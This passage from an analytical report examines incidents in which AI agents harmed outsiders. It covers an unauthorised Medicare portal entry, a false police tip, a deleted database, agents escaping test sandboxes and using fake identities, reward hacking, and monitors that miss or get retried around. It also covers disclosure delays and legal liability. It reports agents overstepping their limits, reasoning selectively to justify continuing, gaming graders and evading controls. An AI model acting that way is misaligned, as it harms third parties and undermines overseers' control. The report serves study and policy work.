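People could not refuse an agent's involvement before they knew about it. Guido van Rossum could tell the Village agents to stop only after one of them had emailed him, and Amanda Stewart could opt out of Amazon's programme only once she knew it existed. PocketOS's customers are a weaker example, because few of them would have thought to refuse a coding agent even if offered the choice.

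The Matplotlib case does not fit this pattern, because the project had a rule against unsupervised agents and Shambaugh enforced it. His refusal led to the attack, so a right to refuse helps only if the agent or its operator respects it.

If Amazon had asked shop owners first, it would have prevented most of the trouble for them, but it would also have lost much of its catalogue because many owners would never have answered. For email, operators could share a list of people who don't want messages from agents. The list would be cheap to run, but the people being bothered would have to sign up for it.

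### The cases compared

In the table, a question mark means that the published evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Case | Broad goal, no rule about outsiders | Access treated as permission | Obstacle worked around | Evidence read in favour of carrying on | No check before irreversible act | No way to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village emails | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
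| Philadelphia tip | Partly | Yes | No | ? | Yes | Partly |
| Matplotlib article | Partly | No | Yes | ? | Yes | No |
| Gym cancellation | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's mistaken orders | No | Yes | ? | ? | No | Yes |
| Mona's duplicate orders | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Medicare portal | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | Partly | No |
| Georgia vote data | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No |
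| PocketOS deletion | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| DataTalks.Club outage | No | No | No | ? | Partly | Partly |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Treating access as permission is the most common cause, with a clear "yes" in seven of the 11 cases. The cases are not a random sample, however, and several entries are judgement calls. For example, someone could argue that Services Australia never had a real chance to refuse the agent that entered its portal.

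The column on evidence has seven question marks because filling it in requires a detailed log. Both clear examples come from operators who published or closely studied their agents' records. This cause may be much more common than the table suggests.

Mona's duplicate orders fit none of the six. They come closest to inadequate memory, which Ezell and colleagues list among their cognitive errors.

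### Careless set-up or a fault in training

Most of the causes in the table look like ordinary negligence, such as a poorly written instruction, an unsecured token or a skipped confirmation step. One view is therefore that agents need the same precautions as any powerful software. The opposing view is that a well-trained agent would have coped with these mistakes, as most employees do, and that developers train models in a way that makes them too willing to finish a task at other people's expense.

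Anthropic moved from the first view towards the second within six weeks. On July 30, it described the break-ins during its hacking tests as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure occurs when a model does not act as its developer intends. The company argued that Claude, which had been wrongly told it was offline, had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

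Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) blamed both operational security and the models. By September 9, Anthropic had named two faults in the models' behaviour. "Biased reasoning" means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and "recklessness" means continuing a task even when this could do harm. The company also regretted making strong claims in July about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude said it believed.

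The best evidence for the change is an experiment that tested whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed the internet was fake. If so, signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to uploading its package, and added such signs. They raised the share of replays in which its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

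The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, written after the September report, still put the main fault in the set-up. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, so the site called them a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate model failures. The shared partner explains how four models reached the internet, but not why some of them continued after detecting that they were on it.

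A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to blame on a misconfiguration, because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of one challenge across several models. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of 43 runs. If those 43 are among the 122, Mythos 5 did this in 21% of its runs and the other models in about 1% of theirs. Because the set-up was the same, the difference must lie in the models, though some of the others may have been less capable of such an attack.

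AISI accepts part of the blame, saying that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Its investigation of the model, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that in simulated copies of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked even where it would say, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and that failures of alignment also contributed.

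### What happened in repeated runs

Anthropic also built simulated tests and ran them many times with eight of its models. In a hacking exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. In a set of ordinary software and data tasks, the model could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in the software tasks |
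|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In its caption for the sandbox results, Anthropic names Mythos 5 as the worst model, but the chart shows Sonnet 4.6 higher. Anthropic is right about the hacking exercise, where Mythos 5 did far more harm than any other model.

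The software tasks are more relevant to everyday agents. Opus 4.6, which ran both the gym agent and the PocketOS agent, tried to leave its sandbox in more than half of the runs, so those two cases may reflect a tendency of the model as well as Bird's and Crane's setups.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the tasks were impossible by design. In the hacking exercise, the models did severe harm only when they reasoned as if at least part of the situation was fake, and it was in fact a simulation. Small differences between models also mean little. Lynch and colleagues ran other simulations 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models.

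Newer models mostly did better. Anthropic credits changes in training, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it comes from awareness, it might disappear outside a test. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, the two newest models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that they were in a simulation, which supports the training explanation. But a model may recognise a simulation without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

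The set-up and the models' training both contributed to the harm, so neither side of the main dispute can explain all these results alone. In the same hacking exercise, the rate of severe harm ranged from 12% to 82% depending on the model. A single note from the operator cut the rate at which Opus 4.7 accessed the real company from 69% to zero. Improving either the set-up or the training could have prevented much of the harm.

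### The suspected link to reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In one training task, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that force-quitting a program broke the instructions, but that the grading covered only the final file.

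Anthropic suspects that flawed training exercises are the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. A model that has learned to get around a badly built exercise may also try to get around a website's fee or a missing password. Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using for this kind of training in spring 2026, including some that models could cheat and some with broken tasks.

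To test the idea, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments in which models could cheat, then ran it in a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face. The altered model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models ever did.

This is good evidence that extensive reward hacking can make a model dangerous to outsiders, but much weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents, because Mythos 5, which behaved worst on the real internet, also scored zero. Anthropic found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning, and mild forms of it did not become more common during training.

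There is better evidence about what the model's training lacked. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the only way to score was to accept failure. The company had weak evidence that this practice made the model lazy, and employees found the version without it much more usable, so Anthropic released that version. It now calls the decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

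This weakens the contrast between negligence and faulty training, since the training itself depended on an ordinary decision about what users would like. It also shows that the safeguard can make a model seem less helpful, because the model accepts failure more readily.

### How good the safeguards are

Anthropic tested several safeguards on records of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its newest monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour "reliably", though the company gives no figure. The anti-hacking filters it uses in its public models would have blocked all three incidents. They reacted almost immediately, probably because the prompt described a hacking exercise, but they also flagged more than 40% of turns when they scored only the models' actions.

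Claude Code's auto mode is closer to what an ordinary customer would have. It checks each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones, but lets the agent continue. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked like a normal exercise. Anthropic counts this as stopping two of the three incidents. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after being blocked and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack.

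None of these tests involved an unwanted email, a false statement or a mistaken purchase. Claude Opus 4.5's thank-you email to Rob Pike contained nothing that a filter for hacking is designed to catch.

The cases in Anthropic's October report include the Philadelphia tip and the Georgia data. Bot Mutiny reports that the company responded to these cases by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". While access is off, the tests cannot harm outsiders, but Anthropic learns less about how its models behave on real websites.

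If the new monitoring blocks every case in the October report, that will be only weak evidence that it will block the next case. The people who build a monitor know the old cases and can adjust it until it catches them. There are also few cases. Even without such adjustment, a monitor that misses one harmful action in ten would catch all of ten known cases about 35% of the time.

New cases may also differ from old ones. Anthropic's testing before release didn't reveal the risk of the July incidents because it had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a real and a simulated internet and had no permitted solution. The results for auto mode, which missed one incident in three, are more informative about new cases than those for the newest monitors, because Anthropic hadn't built auto mode for this kind of failure.

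A stronger test would fix the monitor's design before trying it on cases its builders had never seen, such as the logs of OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal. It should also include thousands of ordinary tasks, to count how often the monitor blocks harmless actions. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the run that produced the malicious package. A monitor that wrongly stopped one action in 1,000 would interrupt a harmless run of that length about twice, and users who were interrupted often enough would probably turn it off.

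## How the harm was discovered, disclosed and repaired

When no monitor stops a harmful action, the person harmed often has difficulty discovering it afterwards, because the developer or operator holds the log of what the agent did.

The four moments that matter to the affected party are the act, its discovery by someone who realises an agent was responsible, notice, and repair. Until discovery, nobody can respond, and evidence may be disappearing because many organisations delete server logs after a few months. Between discovery and notice, the developer knows about the harm but the victim doesn't, so the victim can't close a security hole or correct a record. The time from notice to repair depends on the damage. A police force can delete a false tip in a minute, but Services Australia can't make its program files secret again.

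### The Philadelphia tip

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false murder tip on July 18, 2026. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. (The article's summary says the discovery took two weeks, but the dates in the article contradict this.) CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that, according to the police, Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the tip. Other accounts give October 8, but the police date is probably correct because they received the notice. Anthropic published its report on October 9.

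The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable and put it at two months, but it lasted 81 days. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72. Telling the police on the day it found out would have shortened the delay by nine days, whereas checking the agent's submissions each evening could have prevented nearly all of it.

The delay did little damage because the tip was in a spam folder. If the website had forwarded it, a detective could have spent weeks looking for the invented witness, and nobody at Anthropic would have known to call off the search.

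### The Medicare portal

OpenAI discovered sooner that its agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal, but took longer to tell the portal's owner. Most of the dates below come from government documents that Information Age summarises. They are in Australian time, which puts the entry on June 19. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to June 18, which adds a day to each count of days since the entry.

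| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the act |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security team saw the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirmed the flaw | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learned of it | 92 |
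| September 24 | Albanese announced it | 97 |
| September 29 | OpenAI apologised publicly | 102 |

OpenAI therefore knew about the entry for at least 29 days before it told the agency. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI says it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting a full account is a good reason to delay a public report, but not to delay warning the owner of a server with an open flaw. If OpenAI had briefly told Services Australia in August how the agent got in, the agency could have started repairs and received the details later.

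Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026)) and that it relied on a single email to a generic government inbox. Services Australia provides that inbox for members of the public to report security problems. The choice of address mattered more than the email's tone, which TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* mocks, because staff checked the inbox once a day and didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. A company whose agent has entered a government server should report it by phone.

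The government was slow too. The email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator, and the public heard about it five days later. Some of that time was spent confirming and repairing the flaw, which was sensible to do before an announcement. The tabled messages show that staff also worried OpenAI would go public before the government was ready.

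OpenAI apologized five days after SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) and other outlets reported the prime minister's announcement. "We also should have handled our response better," OpenAI wrote. On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company again admitted that it had handled the incident badly (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).

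### Who noticed first

A person who gets an unwanted email notices it at once, so Rob Pike and Guido van Rossum didn't need the AI Village's operators to tell them that an agent had written to them. Scott Shambaugh also found out quickly, because the matplotlib agent linked to its article in a discussion he was following. Without the link, he might have learned of the article much later or not at all.

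The shop owners in the Amazon case took longer to discover the harm, and some understood the strange orders only after customers complained or another owner posted a video. At PocketOS, Jer Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, but the car rental firms discovered it when people came to collect their cars.

The owners of the computer systems that agents entered often didn't notice, but Hugging Face did. It announced that its systems had been hacked, and OpenAI, the agent's developer, confirmed its involvement five days later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened, so Hugging Face seems to have discovered it first.

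Developers can also take six months or more to discover an incident. The fourth Anthropic hacking incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic says its staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking for such cases. It began its review on July 23, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, and published the first three incidents a week later.

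The victims least able to notice a harm therefore depend most on the developer to search its logs and tell them. Pike would have known about his email even if AI Digest had published nothing, but Services Australia might still not know what happened on June 19.

### What could be repaired, and who did the work

Lost data turned out to be the easiest harm to repair, though partly through luck. Other harms left something that nobody could put back.

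| Case | Repair | Who did the work | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village emails | Operators told the agents to stop | AI Digest | The recipients' lost time |
| Matplotlib article | The agent apologised | Shambaugh, who published his own account | The article, still online |
| Amazon's unwanted listings | Amazon removed them on request | Shop owners found them and opted out | Some "shell" listings |
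| PocketOS deletion | Railway restored the data | Railway, and rental firms that rebuilt bookings by hand | A weekend of disruption |
| Philadelphia tip | None needed beyond identifying it as false | Anthropic and the police, who searched their records | Very little |
| Medicare portal | The agency fixed the flaw; OpenAI apologised and offered money | Mostly Services Australia | Loss of confidentiality |

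In half of these cases, the affected party did much of the investigation and repair. This was partly unavoidable, since OpenAI couldn't have repaired Services Australia's server without even more access to it. But a developer can still hand over the full log of what the agent did, delete its copies of anything the agent took, and pay for the investigation.

OpenAI offered some of this. Its first email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and in September it committed money to improve Australia's cyber defences and set up a local response task force (The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026)). The money is meant more to protect against future attacks than to make up for the hours Services Australia's staff had already spent. In Philadelphia, police officials met Anthropic's representatives after learning about the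 tip (Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026)). That response seems proportionate, since nobody read the tip.

Both companies also described changes to their own systems. OpenAI has blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, and says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and urgently alerted staff. These changes protect websites from future harm but don't repair the harm already done.

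An apology doesn't undo the damage, but it can be useful if it includes an admission the victim can cite. In its apology, OpenAI confirmed that its models had no authorisation, so the government didn't have to argue about whether the portal's data had been public all along.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act covers four kinds of incident:

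1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold for "catastrophic" is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
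4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to produce such deception don't count.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. As amended, it largely follows California's definition of a reportable incident, so it would cover much the same cases but require faster reporting.

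None of the agents doing ordinary work caused a reportable incident under either definition. The false tip, the Medicare entry, the mistaken orders and the deleted databases injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining kind of incident, the fourth, concerns the developer's controls rather than the public, so it doesn't cover an agent lying to a police force or the fake identities that Claude Mythos 5 used on outsiders during the UK AI Security Institute's test.

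The attack on Hugging Face is the case where it is least clear whether California law required a report. OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and coordinated through a secret message board. Lawyers could argue about whether this conduct deceived OpenAI and whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

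Both acts also apply only to developers of very large models, which leaves out operators such as PocketOS and the AI Village's team, and possibly smaller models such as Haiku 4.5. The reports go to a state office, and neither act gives the owner of a hacked website a right to be told about the hack.

If the two acts had covered small harms and required notice to the victim, Anthropic would have met California's deadline in the Philadelphia case with six days to spare but missed New York's by six days. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI would have missed California's deadline by 14 days and New York's by 26. Because both deadlines run from discovery, only a duty to monitor would have shortened the 72 days and 54 days before the companies discovered what their agents had done.

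The European Union's AI Act is broader, because its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report such incidents "without undue delay". Fortune (2026) attributes specific deadlines to the article, 15 days or two for the most severe incidents, but these come from an accompanying code of practice. Fortune was covering a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki as a message board. It is probably right that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose that case, but its broader claim that none required the company to disclose its incidents overlooks SB 53. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the case but would not say when. OpenAI may have been obliged to report it or may have done so out of caution.

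Data breach laws give victims a right to notice only when personal data is involved, and they usually require the organisation that held the data to provide it. In Australia, an agency must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. Services Australia had nothing to report under that rule because there was no evidence that the AI agent had reached personal information. In Anthropic's January incident, however, Claude Opus 4.6 did read personal information. The organisation whose systems it entered may have had to notify people, depending on where the organisation was and what the model read. But the organisation couldn't have done so until it knew about the breach, and Anthropic held the evidence.

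Australia may go further. Information Age reports that the Medicare incident has strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Should companies disclose small incidents?

The strongest evidence for disclosure is that companies found other incidents after the Hugging Face attack became public. OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Australian entries. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's July review, which uncovered the break-ins during its hacking tests, also followed OpenAI's disclosure. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had settled the matter privately, Services Australia's flaw might have gone unfixed for much longer.

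Small incidents can also reveal a fault before it does serious damage. A false tip that landed in a spam folder still shows that an agent will submit invented statements to the police, so other developers can test for this behavior before a detective believes such a tip.

However, disclosure takes time for both developers and the organisations they notify. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, and Services Australia needed four days to confirm one flaw after it saw the email. If developers sent such emails whenever an agent loaded an odd page, security teams would waste much time and might miss the serious ones. Publishing too early can also help attackers. Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its October report partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, although it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House (Anthropic).

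Companies are also penalised for candour. Anthropic's disclosure of the Philadelphia tip made headlines around the world, and almost nobody would have heard about the tip if the company had kept quiet. But keeping quiet also has risks. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident only after a Reuters investigation, and then said that more transparency was needed (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)). Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI about cases similar to the Hugging Face incident, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

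If being caught hiding an incident does ten times as much damage to a company as disclosing it, the company can still expect less damage from hiding it whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. That chance is close to 100% for an unwanted email, because the recipient has it, but may be well under 10% when an agent accesses a server unobtrusively. Voluntary disclosure is therefore least reliable for harms that victims can't see, which is a good argument for legally requiring companies to notify them.

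OpenAI's voluntary reporting system only partly solves the problem of disclosure. On September 16 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new internal process for reporting such problems. The public didn't learn about the Medicare portal for another week. The delay was defensible because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only a day earlier and was still securing its system.

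Separate rules for notifying victims and publishing incidents would ease much of the disagreement. A developer could tell a system's owner within days whenever an agent has entered a closed system, left something behind or submitted a false statement, even if the investigation is unfinished. It could publish later, in batches, leaving out names where a flaw is still unfixed. Visits that looked like ordinary public access would need no notice, which is how OpenAI treated its agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. But the developer would decide which visits looked ordinary, and owners who weren't notified couldn't dispute that decision.

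## Who is responsible for the harm

A prompt warning helps the owner of a website that an agent has entered, but it doesn't settle who pays for the clean-up. Nobody at OpenAI decided to enter the Medicare portal, and the agent that did so has no money. Most lawyers and officials who have addressed the problem hold that people answer for their agents. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can hold the agent itself liable.
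2. The law attributes what a tool does to whoever deploys it.
3. The deployer owed the outsider a duty, usually to take reasonable care, and broke it.
4. The outsider suffered a loss that the law recognises.

If all four hold, the deployer owes the outsider compensation. The first two are fairly secure, but most of the outsiders in the documented cases would probably lose on the third or fourth.

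### An agent is not a legal person

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued to keep the assistant out of its store, and in August 2026 a US appeals court had to decide who was entering Amazon's computers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Milan Smith called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

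The law treats companies as persons, though they aren't human, because that is useful. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most advanced robots, so that they could pay for damage they caused. If the agent that harmed Scott Shambaugh had had that status, along with its own funds and insurance, he could have sued it even while its operator stayed anonymous.

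Making AI agents legal persons would work only if the law required someone to fund them. Otherwise, it would mostly protect the people who run them. Tenner, the agent that emailed Bruce Schneier, had a wallet holding $4.75. If Tenner were a legal person, its operator could have owed nothing for any harm beyond that amount. Companies also limit their owners' losses, but they have directors, accounts and a registered address.

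### Who answers for a tool

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada denied that it was liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but the airline refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal interpreted the airline's defence as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

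The decision supports the second premise, but it came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer who used the chatbot, so the airline plainly owed him accurate information. The decision therefore doesn't establish whether an operator owes anything to a stranger.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A shop can therefore usually hold a customer to an order that the customer's agent placed. But applying the federal rule requires first deciding whose action it was, which is difficult when an agent ignores its instructions.

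On September 25, 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, applied the same reasoning to "rogue" AI. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson called describing agents in human terms an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

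That is true of an agent that does what it was told, but most of the agents in these cases did something they had not been told to do. Andrew Bird asked for a better place on a waiting list, and his agent cancelled a stranger's booking. Even employers, who answer for what employees do in the course of their work, are usually not responsible for what employees do purely for their own ends. A lawyer could argue that the agent wrote the article about Shambaugh purely for its own ends.

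The comparison with employees fails because an agent, unlike an employee, can't be sued. If the operator isn't responsible either, the stranger bears the whole loss, even though the operator chose to run a program known to be unpredictable and could have switched it off. California has largely accepted this view. Under its AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who built, altered or only ran an AI system can't use the defense that the AI was to blame, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

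### The FTC inquiry

Five days after Ferguson spoke, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as well as the evaluator METR. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The later attack on Hugging Face made the inquiry more urgent.

The FTC planned to demand information formally and compel executives to testify. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls the inquiry the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. It also reports that Ferguson thinks developers should be liable if agents they instruct in hacking tests hack someone real. At the end of September, the FTC was still preparing its demands and had not established whether any company broke the law. In *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and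 METR*, Capelouto and Gold (2026) expected the demands within weeks.

The FTC can sue over unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Outsiders can rarely avoid an agent they don't know about. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1980, a small harm to many people can count as substantial injury, so the FTC might be able to act on unwanted emails that no recipient would sue over. It would have more trouble with the Philadelphia tip or the Medicare portal, because a police force and a foreign government agency aren't really consumers.

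Ferguson has not always favoured holding developers liable. Two years earlier, Zweifel-Keegan recalls, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that other people might misuse a general-purpose tool without the developer doing anything wrong. The FTC has since cancelled that order. His dissent is compatible with his later position because the developers or their partners started the agents in the hacking tests. Together, the two positions suggest that Ferguson would first consider the operator's liability when a customer's agent causes the harm.

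### Laws that require intent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. As far as the evidence shows, nobody at OpenAI intended to enter the Medicare portal. The agent was trying to get in, but its aim doesn't count because it isn't a person, which makes the law harder to use here.

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, though he agrees that agents do not act independently of their creators. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, goes further, warning that an agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

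Weil's warning is persuasive about crimes but probably too strong about lawsuits, because the law of negligence doesn't require anyone to have intended harm. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and caused the loss as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

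B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

Under the earlier assumptions about the AI Village's thank-you emails, checking each message takes one minute, and each email that arrives takes two minutes of the recipient's time. If every email arrives, the expected loss is two minutes per email, and skipping the check is careless. In the autumn campaign only about 36 of 300 emails arrived, so P was 0.12 and the expected loss was 0.24 minutes, less than the minute needed to check. The operators would therefore benefit from their agents' tendency to make up addresses. Adding the harm to Heifer International, whose endorsement the agents invented, could easily reverse the result. Judges rarely put numbers into the formula, and this example shows how much the result can depend on which losses they count.

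It is also hard to prove what a careful operator would have done with a technology this new. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court found no negligence, partly because OpenAI warned its users about such errors. But those warnings reached the journalist, who didn't believe the claim, whereas the matplotlib agent's article carried no similar warning for its readers.

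The standard of care will probably rise. In an analysis summarised by PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz cautions that care considered reasonable today may look like negligence once the industry agrees on its practices. Each published incident also makes the next one easier to foresee, so someone who gives an unsupervised agent a blog now has had more warning than the matplotlib operator had in February 2026.

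### Developer, operator and user

"Whoever deploys it" can describe more than one party. A sensible starting point is to ask who controlled the thing that failed.

| Party | What it controls | When it should bear most of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards, warnings | The agent does serious harm on an ordinary task, with sensible instructions and access |
| Operator | The goal, the access, supervision | The goal was reckless, the access excessive, or the operator ignored complaints |
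| User | The request and any approval | The user asked for the harmful act or knowingly approved it |

Courts do not yet have a clear rule for dividing losses. One court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers using it. Workday might therefore be directly liable. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that its product was defective.

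Businesses can also divide a loss among themselves by contract, but Frankfurt Kurnit points out that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. A car-rental firm could therefore seek compensation first from PocketOS, which had agreed to keep its records, subject to the terms of their contract. PocketOS could then argue with Anysphere, Anthropic and Railway about their shares of the loss.

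There is a good case for making developers pay more often, because they have the money and many of the logs, and one change to a model can protect everybody. But Anthropic could not have narrowed the permissions on Jer Crane's access token, and the makers of OpenClaw can't stop a stranger from adding "don't back down" to a personality file on a home computer. If developers paid for all the harm, operators would have less reason to be careful.

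An anonymous operator is the hardest to hold responsible. Shambaugh could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to make GitHub and the model companies identify the account holder. American courts usually require evidence that a claim has merit before they unmask an anonymous speaker. The operator had also spread the agent's work across several model companies. Shambaugh might pay for the whole lawsuit and then find that the operator has no money. Model companies could verify the identity of anyone who runs an agent that can publish or send messages, which would make such cases easier but would take privacy away from many harmless operators.

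### Losses the law does not count

A former Intel employee, Ken Hamidi, sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff. Intel complained that employees had wasted time on them. In 2003 the California Supreme Court ruled against the company on its claim of trespass, because the emails had not damaged or slowed its computers. Rob Pike received one email, so the same claim from him would be even weaker. The federal anti-spam law wouldn't help him either, because it mainly covers commercial messages and lets internet providers and public authorities sue, but not ordinary recipients.

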